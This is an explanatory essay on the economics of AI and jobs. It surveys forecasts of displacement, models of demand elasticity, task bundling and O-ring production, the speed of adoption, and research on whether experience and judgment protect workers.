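Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* gives an economic mechanism for the comparison with horses, based on which resource is scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, he says, that resource was land. Population grew until most people had just enough to live on, so an additional worker added little. Factories then made it possible to produce far more without more land. People could build machines faster than the population grew, and every machine needed workers, so workers became the scarce resource. Korinek credits this scarcity for the roughly twentyfold rise in living standards in rich countries since then. If AI and robots can do the work, a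 company can add labor by building another server farm or robot, so the supply of labor no longer depends on the number of people. Competition then pushes the wage for any job toward the cost of the machine that can do it.

On this view, workers' current gains are weak evidence about their future. Korinek describes a simulation he ran with Donghyun Suh in which wages rise as machines take over more tasks, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks and each of them supports more output. Once machines do about 80% of tasks, wages fall sharply because too many workers compete for the remaining work. Korinek says the 80% figure depends on particular assumptions, and he wants only to show that such a reversal is possible. A weakness of this kind of theory is that rising wages are consistent with both the alarmed view and its opposite until the reversal happens.

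Amodei also answers the objection that people will keep a comparative advantage in something. In theory, it is worth giving people work even if AI is better at everything. But if an AI system is a thousand times faster than a person, an hour of human work saves it only 3.6 seconds, and explaining the task may take longer than that. Even where hiring a person is worthwhile, the wage could be very low.

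### The weakest claim

The claim that displaced workers will have no other jobs to move to is the weakest of the four. AI is quickly getting better at knowledge work on repeatable tests. Lower costs largely follow from that, and the dispute over adoption is mostly about how long it will take. But where displaced workers would go depends on jobs that may not exist yet, on what consumers will want to spend money on, and on how soon robots become cheap and common.

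Korinek makes one of the best arguments against this case. He estimates that only 10% to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive and that most work has some physical part. Even an AI that could do every office task perfectly would leave a great deal for people to do in hospitals, in kitchens and on building sites. He expects investors to put huge sums into automating physical work too, and Amodei thinks AI will speed up the development of robots. Both may be right, but factories have to build each robot, whereas copying software costs almost nothing.

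The claim is stronger if "comparable" refers to pay. A paralegal who loses her job may well find work as a care assistant, but at lower wages and with no use for her training. Many former factory workers had similar experiences. The displacement argument therefore supports a prediction of large losses of income and status among knowledge workers better than one of mass unemployment.

Korinek thinks the damage to workers would eventually appear as lower wages. Nearly everyone of working age who can work wants to, so when employers need less labor, pay falls until most people have jobs again. The number of jobs might end up close to where it started.

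### Forecasts and what they measure

Forecasters often seem to disagree more than they do because they are predicting different things. In his best-known forecast, Amodei told the news site Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025) that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Tawil gives two more extreme forecasts, from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders and from Matthew Barnett, a startup founder.

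Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published a much less alarming forecast in July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why...* that McCrory found AI had not materially raised US unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2024), a paper by International Monetary Fund staff, is often quoted alongside these forecasts, although it estimates jobs' exposure to AI without predicting when they will be affected.

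| Source | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Loss of entry-level white-collar jobs, and US unemployment | Could be half of such jobs, and 10–20% unemployment, in 1–5 years |
| Sanders's office | US jobs that AI could replace | Nearly 100 million in ten years |
| Barnett | Chance that wages fall below what people need to survive | 1 in 3 within 20 years, 2 in 3 within 100 |
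| McCrory, July 2026 | US unemployment caused by AI | No noticeable rise within a year |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Date when AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median expert), 2047 (median superforecaster) |
| International Monetary Fund, January 2024 | Jobs exposed to AI | About 40% worldwide, 60% in rich countries |

The 2050 date is for a much harder achievement than the one Amodei describes. The AI has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single profession where it falls short would delay the milestone. To displace a large number of beginners, AI only needs to match them in enough occupations at a lower cost. Someone could consistently expect that in 2032 and the institute's milestone in 2050. The medians are also conditional on the milestone arriving this century, so anyone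 who thinks it may take longer would give a later date. On the other hand, the institute asked its questions in April and May 2026, before the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose above 40%.

Amodei's forecast has also changed. In the January 2026 essay he wrote of AI displacing half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but a few paragraphs later he described those jobs as "being disrupted", which could mean only that the work changes. He also said that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. In May, Lichtenberg reports, he stressed that people would do more of the work that AI did not do. In June he wrote of a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss, which is much harder to prove wrong than a forecast with a percentage and a deadline.

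His figure for unemployment is the easiest to check, and it requires an enormous disruption. The US labor force is roughly 170 million people, so going from 4.2% to 10% unemployment would add about 10 million to the unemployed. How many jobs would have to disappear depends on how long people take to find new ones:

$$\text{extra unemployed} \approx \text{jobs lost per year} \times \text{years out of work}$$

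If displaced workers found jobs after six months, AI would have to eliminate 20 million jobs a year to keep 10 million more people unemployed. If they took two years, 5 million a year would be enough. The forecast therefore depends as much on how long workers take to find new jobs as on how many jobs AI can do. It could also prove wrong even if workers did badly, because many of them might give up looking or take worse jobs.

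McCrory and Amodei could both be right, because McCrory's forecast covers one year and Amodei's first deadline is 2030. McCrory did not rule out a drastic change if AI begins to automate innovation itself. Anthropic's announcement *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with Amodei's June essay, proposes different government responses to unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and an unprecedented level. For the last, Anthropic suggests new taxes and ways to replace the wages of much of the workforce, such as a basic income, but says it is less certain of the right answers.

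## The case that jobs will adapt and new work will appear

Many economists accept that AI will do a large share of office tasks but doubt that office jobs will disappear as a result. Cheaper services can bring in more customers. Employers often cannot separate the tasks AI does well from the rest of a job. Organizations may need decades to reorganize around the technology.

### Cheaper output and the demand for it

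Suppose AI halves the labor needed to make something, and the price halves as well. What happens to employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. With an elasticity of ε, halving the price multiplies sales by 2 to the power ε. Each sale now needs half the labor, so employment changes by a factor of

$$2^{\varepsilon} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

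At an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise to 1.41 times their old level and employment falls to 0.71 of its old level. At an elasticity of 2, sales quadruple and employment doubles.

But the price halves only if wages are the whole cost. If wages are half the cost and the rest (rent, materials, equipment) stays the same, halving the labor lowers the price by only a quarter. The results are then much worse for workers:

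| Price elasticity | Employment if the price halves | Employment if the price falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.89 |

With the smaller price cut, employment holds steady only if the elasticity is about 2.4.

The cost of the AI matters too. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) warns that AI could hurt workers if it is only slightly better than they are, because it takes their work without making anything much cheaper. Suppose wages are again the whole cost, and AI does half the hours of work for 90% of what workers were paid to do them. The price falls by 5%, and even with a demand elasticity of 2, employment drops to 55% of its old level. If the AI were almost free, employment would nearly double.

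Farming is the standard example of low elasticity. Food became much cheaper to produce, but people can eat only so much, and most farm jobs disappeared. Software is the usual example of high elasticity. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that the amount of software in the world has grown about a millionfold. A modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. The number of American programmers grew from almost none around 1950 to millions, even though better tools made each of them more productive.

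That history is better evidence for this case than the last few years are. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Federal Reserve economists, which found that employment of software developers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The study leaves out self-employed developers, so the true slowdown may be smaller. Even so, it suggests that demand for software has not yet grown fast enough to make up for the hours AI saves.

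Translators are somewhere in between. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan noted that AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed roughly stable. In the simplest version of the calculation, an elasticity of about 1 would produce this result.

Those who expect displacement reply that demand can saturate, as it eventually did for cloth. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* expects the same with AI, with plenty of work at first and then fewer people producing the same output. An elasticity measured today may therefore poorly predict the effect of the next price cut. In law, Narayanan expects more work for lawyers because AI makes it easier to file lawsuits, while Tawil doubts that companies would sue twice as often if legal services cost half as much.

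When a product gets cheaper, people can also spend what they save on something else, and new technology has created new kinds of work before, including most of the job titles Americans held in 2018. Tawil describes a study of Finnish firms that bought industrial automation between 1994 and 2018. Their employment rose by 23% because they used the machines to make new products rather than to replace workers. He expects AI to create work for people who install, test and monitor it, and thinks it could make new businesses cheaper to start. But AI might also do some of the work of designing and selling new products, which the Finnish machines could not do.

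### Why a job can outlast most of its tasks

The economist Luis Garicano argues that "labour markets price jobs, not tasks". In *The task is not the job*, published in Silicon Continent, he distinguishes between weak and strong bundles of tasks. In a weak bundle, an employer can cheaply separate the tasks AI does from the rest, so the worker's role shrinks. In a strong bundle, separating them is expensive, so the worker keeps the whole job and uses AI for some of it. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by Garicano, Li and Wu, develops the idea as a formal model.

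Travel agents had a weak bundle of tasks, because customers could search for flights and book hotels online without them. Employment at travel agencies is now more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. Most agents went into other work, and those who remained shifted to planning expensive, personalized trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano takes this as evidence that automation left the remaining agents with the valuable part of the job, but the average would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had left.

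An accountant's tasks are more tightly bundled than a bookkeeping clerk's. Accountants interpret tax law for particular clients, sign audits that banks and regulators rely on, and are legally responsible if those audits are wrong. In a 2013 study, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94% probability of automation for accountants and auditors. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 1.6 million of them and projects that their number will grow 5% in the decade to 2034, while the number of bookkeeping clerks falls 6%.

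Garicano argues that some bundles of tasks are hard to separate, partly because employers can't always predict which task a customer will need. A routine call about a software bug may turn out to involve a serious problem with the customer's account. His co-author Yanhui Wu studied a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialized AI model for two years. The firm still needed human agents to recognize what customers were not saying outright, and a manager said that switching between AI and people would cost too much.

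Doing one task can also make someone better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. When AI drafts something and a person signs it, it is hard to tell which of them caused a mistake, so clients and regulators want a person to be responsible for all of it.

Garicano applies the point about responsibility to managers. Marketing wants money for advertising, engineering wants it for computing, and somebody has to decide who gets it. A construction contract may set a deadline but not cover what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. People accept a manager's decision partly because the firm can fire her for it, and nobody can sue or fire an AI agent in the same way. He concedes that AI could in principle acquire this kind of standing, but courts, licensing bodies and company registries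 would have to change first.

### The O-ring model

Some jobs are hard to split up because one badly done task can ruin the whole. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to the tasks within a job, and models output as the product of the tasks' qualities, not their sum.

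Take a job with ten tasks, each done at a quality of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The quality of the finished work is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If the quality of finished work is the product of the quality of its ten tasks, improving one task adds more when the other nine are done well. When the other nine are each at 0.9, their product is 0.39, so raising the tenth from 0.9 to 1 adds only about 0.04 to the final quality. If AI then does those nine perfectly, the same improvement adds 0.1. The final quality before that improvement is now 0.9 instead of 0.35, and all of the remaining shortfall is in the one task that the person still does, so an employer has good reason to pay for someone who does it well.

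Automation also frees time for the remaining tasks, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism. They assume that a task's quality rises in proportion to the time spent on it. If AI takes over one of the ten tasks, the worker has a ninth more time for each of the others, which raises their quality from 0.9 to 1. The quality of the finished work then equals the quality of the AI's task. Any AI quality above 0.35 is an improvement, so an AI much worse than the worker at its task can still make the worker more productive.

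The model's assumption about extra time is optimistic, since an extra hour on a report may help but a tenth hour on the same page probably won't. Many jobs also include tasks that can go badly without ruining the rest. The model best fits work such as surgery or auditing, where a single failure can do serious damage. For such work, it gives a reason to expect exposure scores to overstate job losses.

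Software development shows what happens when AI speeds up only part of a job. Narayanan and Kapoor divide much knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it, and checking and delivering the result, and they argue that AI is compressing the middle step. In his talk, Narayanan put coding and debugging at perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly, an engineer could finish at most 1.5 times as much. In a study of 100,000 developers that he and Kapoor cite, AI agents increased the code developers wrote eightfold but the software they released by only 30%, which is consistent with this limit.

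A gain of that size can still cost jobs. If engineers need a third less time for each product and the price falls by a third, a demand elasticity of 0.5 would cut employment by about 18%. The limit also holds only while people do the deciding and checking. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI becomes good at both, societies can use laws and professional norms to keep people accountable for the results. The protection is therefore partly a political choice that governments and companies could later reverse.

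### When AI can do the last task

The O-ring model protects workers only as long as a person has to do at least one task. Suppose the worker with one task left could produce $1,000 of output a day if the work were perfect. At a quality of 0.9, the firm gets $900, pays the worker $300 and keeps $600. A machine that does the last task for $50 a day is more profitable once its quality exceeds 0.65. The firm would accept worse work because it saves the whole salary.

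Automating only some of a job's tasks doesn't save the salary, because someone still has to do the rest. Imas concludes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that companies have the strongest incentive to automate jobs with few tasks. He worries more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants have higher AI exposure scores. About 3 million Americans drive trucks. On long routes, other people often do the loading and planning, so a reliable self-driving truck could replace nearly everything the driver does. Companies such as Aurora Innovation already run autonomous trucks on some routes. To replace a consultant, AI would have to research, analyze, present and maintain the client's support.

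Gans and Goldfarb find that firms can switch to automation suddenly even when the technology improves gradually. A reader's comment on Imas's essay applies this to office workers, who might become more valuable with each task AI takes over until it takes over the last one. Rising pay in a partly automated job is therefore weak evidence that the job is safe.

### Redesigning jobs around AI

Employers can also reorganize the work so that the bundle of tasks no longer protects workers. Garicano's argument depends on the cost of passing work back and forth between AI and people. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that firms can avoid that cost by giving AI a whole chain of consecutive steps, including some that people do better.

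Suppose an insurance office handles a claim in three steps: extracting the facts, resolving an unclear detail and writing a letter. AI does the first and last steps for $1 each. The middle step costs $10 if a person does it and $12 if AI does. If it also costs $3 to pass the file to the person and $3 to pass it back, using both costs $18, while using AI alone costs $14. The office gives AI all three steps, even though a person is cheaper at one of them.

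Demirer and colleagues found that, in existing use, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps next to it. This fits this account, but it doesn't prove that the time and effort of handing work over is the reason, since neighboring steps may just be similar to each other.

Handoff costs give a firm a reason to assign the whole bundle of tasks to either a person or an AI, whichever can do all of it acceptably. In the Hangzhou firm that was the human agent, but if AI becomes good enough at the delicate calls, the same costs would give the firm a reason to replace the person with AI. Tests on complete projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, are therefore more relevant to Garicano's argument than tests on single tasks.

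A strong bundle can also protect one worker while another is displaced. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a top job may survive while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. For example, a law partner might keep her job by using AI to draft documents that a paralegal used to draft. A survey of partners alone would then suggest that the profession had adapted well, because it would leave out the paralegals who lost their jobs.

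### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the effects on the economy will take decades, whatever AI can do in a laboratory. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It separates the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy, and argues that each stage can move only so fast. Better models speed up only the early stages. The spread of products still takes time because people have to learn how to use them and organizations have to change.

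Narayanan uses the history of electricity to explain the delay. Early factory owners replaced a large steam engine with an electric generator but kept the gears and belts that carried power through the building. This helped little. They gained much more when they delivered power wherever it was needed and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. That also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and it took 40 years. He argues that the equivalent changes for AI have barely begun, even in software.

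Reliability is another obstacle. An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, and a company could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, so someone would have to check all its work. Narayanan's team found that accuracy rose sharply over roughly two years of models, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Those results, from July 2026, do not cover the latest models. Narayanan also points to professional knowledge that the models lack.

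User numbers can make adoption look faster than it is. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, reported in September 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after they came out. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cited an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These figures predate the wide use of coding agents.

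### Managers who like having staff

Some people think managers will keep employees even when AI could do their work. The political writer Richard Hanania made this case in a November 2026 essay, which *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes. Hanania listed eight reasons a middle manager might keep employees whose reports AI could write. For example, the manager may enjoy having people to boss around, want someone to share the blame when things go wrong, need loyal allies in office politics, or not want to feel like a bad person for cutting jobs.

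Acting on these motives costs money, so they protect jobs best where competition is weak and profits are good. Goldman Sachs economists think AI displacement is only delayed, and expect larger effects after 2027. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs to AI over the whole transition, mostly during downturns. Lichtenberg notes that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. A manager who has avoided layoffs for years may have to make them all at once in a recession. The motives Hanania describes also do little for job applicants, because a manager can be loyal to current staff and still leave vacancies unfilled.

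Some chief executives already say they are cutting staff because of AI. Farrell (2026), in *AI Isn't Management. Try Explaining That to Matthew Prince*, discusses an article by Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince said Cloudflare had laid off more than 20% of its employees while growing by 30%, and he expected this to become normal within a year. Farrell is scathing about his reasoning, and executives have reasons to present cuts as a sign of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at several companies that blamed AI for layoffs and found other pressures in each case. The payments company Block, for example, had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic. Still, a chief executive can overrule a middle manager who wants to keep a team together.

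### Whether software spreads faster than machinery

The electricity comparison may exaggerate how long AI will take to spread. *ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI to search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. It adds that surveys of individual adults miss companies that build AI into their systems. An office can start using a new model the day it comes out, without the new motors and rearranged machines that factories needed for electricity.

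In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that new AI features reach users immediately, unlike those of earlier technologies, but they think this speeds up adoption only slightly because habits and organizations still change slowly. Search engines and smartphones mostly required individuals to learn something new, while replacing an insurance company's claims department also requires new procedures, contracts and sometimes laws. Their argument is strongest for regulated work in large, old organizations.

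New companies don't have old departments to reorganize. In an experiment Tawil cites, early-stage startups chosen at random for training in how to use AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. The result concerns revenue, not jobs, and a small startup is very different from a bank. But it somewhat supports Amodei's expectation that startups will take customers from older firms that are slow to change.

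Software development has also changed faster than a decades-long timetable would suggest. Noahpinion observes that companies could still judge software engineers by how well they wrote code in 2025, but by 2026 AI was writing the code and companies needed another test. The engineers still had jobs, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of which work remains. Their estimate of how fast work will change is harder to defend, and they concede in AI as Normal Technology that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

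## The case that experience and judgment keep their value

If AI does the middle part of knowledge work and leaves people to decide what to do and check the result, workers who are good at deciding and checking are the most likely to keep their jobs. Many people expect these to be the experienced workers. They argue that years of practice teach things no textbook contains, and that this knowledge will be much harder for AI to learn than anything in print.

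### From Polanyi to routine tasks

The argument is older than modern AI. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A child, for example, learns to ride a bicycle by trying, without studying the physics. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane applied this idea to jobs. They argued that computers would take over only routine tasks, where a programmer could spell out all the steps in advance, and would make people more productive at tasks that need problem-solving or complex communication. This became known as the routine-task hypothesis.

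It was largely right for the computers of that period. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared the tasks in US Labor Department job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. About two thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine, compared with one sixth of the new ones. Routine tasks fell from half of all tasks to about a third.

Machine learning undermined the premise. A diagnostic system that a programmer builds around ten symptoms will never discover that an eleventh matters, but a system that learns from patients' records can. Autor and Thompson now think that AI has "arguably overcome" the obstacle Polanyi described. Autor calls this "Polanyi's revenge", because computers now have abilities that they cannot explain to people. AI may still lack good examples to learn from, for example when nobody writes down what a nurse notices at the bedside, but employers can sometimes fix that.

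### Skill, judgment and wisdom

People who say that experience will keep its value may mean tacit skill, judgment or wisdom, and the case for each is different. A nurse in a ward for premature babies uses tacit skill to notice that a baby looks ill before any test shows it. Deciding whether to wake the doctor over a vague sign takes judgment about a particular case. Wisdom also includes choosing goals, such as whether the staff should keep trying to prolong a baby's life when treatment causes pain and is unlikely to work.

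Aristotle called good judgment about how to act *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. He distinguished it from cleverness, the ability to reach whatever goal one has, because a clever person with a bad goal does more harm. He also thought it took time to acquire. Young people can excel at geometry, he observed, but they lack practical wisdom because it deals with particular situations, which people learn about through experience.

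Psychologists have found that experience alone is not enough to make people wise. From the 1980s, Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin asked people to think aloud about hard problems in life, such as what to do when a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. The researchers gave high scores to people who considered the person's circumstances, other people's values and the limits of their own knowledge. Average scores rose until about the age of 25 and then hardly changed until about 75. Igor Grossmann and colleagues found in 2010 that older Americans reasoned better about social conflicts. The evidence is therefore mixed, but it doesn't support a general rule that older workers are wiser.

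### How automation can make expertise more valuable

Autor and Thompson's model gives a different reason to expect experience to keep its value, one that applies whether or not the experience is tacit. They assume that a worker can do every task up to her own level of expertise and none above it, and that she has to do all the tasks in her occupation that machines don't do. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

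Put expertise on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that machines can do every expert task up to level *m*. A worker with expertise *e* can do a job whose hardest task is at level *d* only if

$$d \le \max(e, m)$$

If a job's hardest task requires expertise of 0.6 and machines have reached only 0.3, workers with expertise below 0.6 cannot do the job. Machines do its easier tasks, so each worker produces more and earns more. Pay keeps rising as machines advance to 0.4 and 0.5. When machines reach 0.6, they can do the hardest task, and anyone can do what is left. Pay drops at once to the level of other jobs that need no expertise, and employment jumps.

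In practice, machines do not always take over tasks in order from easiest to hardest, so some jobs lose their hardest task early. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers. Knowing a city's streets used to set them apart, until satellite navigation gave everyone the same knowledge. As a result, wages fell and many more people became drivers.

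### Bookkeepers and warehouse clerks

Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk that together show both effects. Software left accounting clerks with the problem-solving and inventory clerks with counting, stocking and weighing. The table shows the number of each and their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
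|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks started out earning more. By 2018 accounting clerks earned 46% more than they did.

An occupation can also go through both changes, one after the other. Amazon's inventory systems first removed most of the thinking from warehouse jobs, and in 2013 an undercover worker there complained that "we don't think for ourselves". Amazon is now trying to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades. Autor and Thompson expect that the remaining jobs could require more expertise and pay better, though there would be fewer of them.

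The study tested the idea on 303 American occupations, measuring expertise by the words in job descriptions. A word counts as expert if it is rare and appears mainly in one field. "Elasticity" counts because it usually signals economics, but "pernicious" doesn't because it could appear in any field, even though it is rare. The study then matched tasks from 1977 with tasks from 2018 by meaning to find which had disappeared, such as file clerks punching data into cards.

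This measure of expertise is crude. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much, and vague phrases such as "improve efficiency" lower executives' scores. The measure still predicts pay. When an occupation's average expertise rose by one standard deviation, a little less than the gap between a proofreader and an electrician, its pay rose by about 18% relative to other occupations. A rise of only a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5% less employment. A 10% increase in an occupation's number of tasks went with about 3% more pay and 14% more employment. But changes in expertise explained only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that other factors had not already explained, so most of the change in an occupation's pay had other causes.

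Employers might also have changed a job's tasks because its pay had changed. To deal with this, Autor and Thompson used only the 1977 descriptions to calculate how each occupation's average expertise would change if every routine task vanished. Relative pay later fell in occupations that stood to lose expertise and rose in those that stood to gain it.

The result for employment is weaker. The estimate was close to zero until the study dropped four occupations whose employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators, and then it was ten times as large. The study also had to leave out typists, bank tellers and mail carriers, because every task in those jobs counted as routine and no others remained to measure. It is therefore a good guide to jobs that machines partly automate but a poor one to jobs they can take over completely, which most worry people who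 fear displacement.

The model also assumes that demand is elastic. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because software made each clerk so productive that firms needed fewer of them.

### AI in a beginner's job and a veteran's

This model implies Davis's point that textbook knowledge is the expert part of a new graduate's job but a chore for a veteran. Suppose a trainee auditor matches receipts, which scores 2 out of 10 for difficulty, and applies textbook accounting rules, which scores 5. A senior auditor applies the same rules and also judges whether the client's explanations are believable, which scores 8. If AI takes over the rules, the average difficulty of the trainee's work falls from 3.5 to 2, and that of the senior's work rises from 6.5 to 8. Many more people can then do the trainee's job, while the senior's is still limited to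 those who can judge the client's explanations.

Autor and Thompson expect the same in software. AI gives senior engineers more time for design and difficult problems, but it does the basic programming that employers used to pay junior engineers for. Their model predicts lower starting pay but possibly more jobs, as people who know what they want to build enter the field without deep technical skills. So far, though, young Americans in fields exposed to AI have had trouble getting hired. A likely reason is that once AI does the main part of a trainee's job, a senior colleague can take on the rest, so employers do not have to keep the job.

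In the model, experienced people benefit only as long as AI does the easier parts of their jobs and not the hardest. Diagnosis is among the most expert things doctors do, so their pay may fall if AI does it well. Nurse practitioners could then do work that only doctors do now, if regulators let them, and might earn more. A doctor with thirty years' experience would be in the same position as the taxi driver, however much of her skill was tacit.

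### When experience makes people accurate

All of this assumes that experience makes people better at their work, which is not always true. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when professionals can trust their intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders whose intuition is impressive. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

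Both accept that skilled intuition means recognizing patterns stored in memory. It therefore develops only where there are regular patterns to recognize and people get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Burning buildings usually show some warning signs before they collapse, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Stock prices change without such signs, because if public information reliably predicted a price, the price would already reflect it.

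Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions. Some of them could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests did, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they had noticed. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. In a follow-up study, researchers confirmed the results with nurses at a second hospital, and they created a course to teach new nurses the signs. This is good evidence that experience teaches real skills, but it also shows that tacit knowledge can be codified, and a beginner or an AI system can then learn it.

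Kahneman and Klein summarize a 1992 review by James Shanteau of how well experienced people perform in different occupations.

| Result | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Genuine expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance despite experience | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
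| Some of each | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Auditors may be reliable at judging hard data, such as unpaid bills, but much less reliable at spotting signs of fraud. So a bookkeeper's hunch that an invoice is suspicious may be less reliable than it feels.

Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, followed 170 therapists and 6,591 patients, with nearly five years of data on the average therapist. On the whole, the therapists did not get better. According to FORRT's catalogue of replications, a 2022 repeat by Germer and colleagues also found largely no link between experience and results. Therapists often get little feedback on their decisions, and when Goldberg and others studied a group with clearer feedback, they found signs that therapists can improve. Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical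 Judgment Project*, pooled studies of how accurately clinicians judge their patients and found that experience helped only slightly.

Experienced people are also poor judges of their own accuracy. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate. An experienced worker's confidence that no machine could do her job is therefore weak evidence that she is right.

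High pay for experience doesn't prove better judgment. Davis treats a large experience premium as a sign that a job needs tacit knowledge, and by his figures experienced credit analysts earn more than twice as much as beginners. Yet Kahneman and Klein cite personal loan approval as an example of a decision that lenders should leave to algorithms. Few borrowers default, the warning signs are weak, and automated decisions have proved faster, cheaper and fairer. Some of the premium may instead reflect client contacts or responsibility for larger loans.

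### Matching the result without copying the judgment

Daniel Susskind argues that people who defend human judgment often confuse a result with the way people have usually reached it. Medical diagnosis, for example, used to depend on doctors' judgment. Many systems now diagnose as accurately as doctors without reproducing that judgment, in some cases by comparing a photograph of a patient's problem with thousands of earlier ones.

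A machine may need only a simple formula to judge more accurately than an expert. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's decisions and tested both on new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it weighed the scores the same way every time, while people often reach different conclusions about the same case on different days.

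Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgments with the results of a mechanical rule, such as a formula. The rule was more accurate in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein think that people do worse than rules mainly where the signs are weak, and that people usually learn what matters when the signs are clear and feedback is quick.

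Experienced workers have a smaller advantage than it first seems. Where patterns are regular and feedback is clear, the same feedback could train a machine if someone records it. Where patterns are weak, experienced people may be little better than beginners, and a formula may beat both. Experience is most valuable where people can learn from practice but a machine has too few recorded cases, or where conditions change so fast that old cases mislead it. Some experienced doctors are also good at noticing when a patient fits no familiar category, so they know to stop relying on habit and look further.

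Kahneman and Klein also want people to supervise algorithms, partly in case conditions change. Experienced workers could be a natural fit for that job. However, people tend to become passive and less watchful when a machine is in charge, so someone who does the work well may not be good at checking a machine that does it.

Susskind's objection is weakest against wisdom, because it relies on comparing results. Doctors can check whether a diagnosis was right, but no test will show whether a dying patient should have chosen surgery or more time at home. Autor and Thompson think human values and judgment may become more important as AI spreads, since someone must decide which problems it should solve and what it should aim for. Many people also believe humans should make certain decisions, such as sentencing criminals, even if a machine would decide better.

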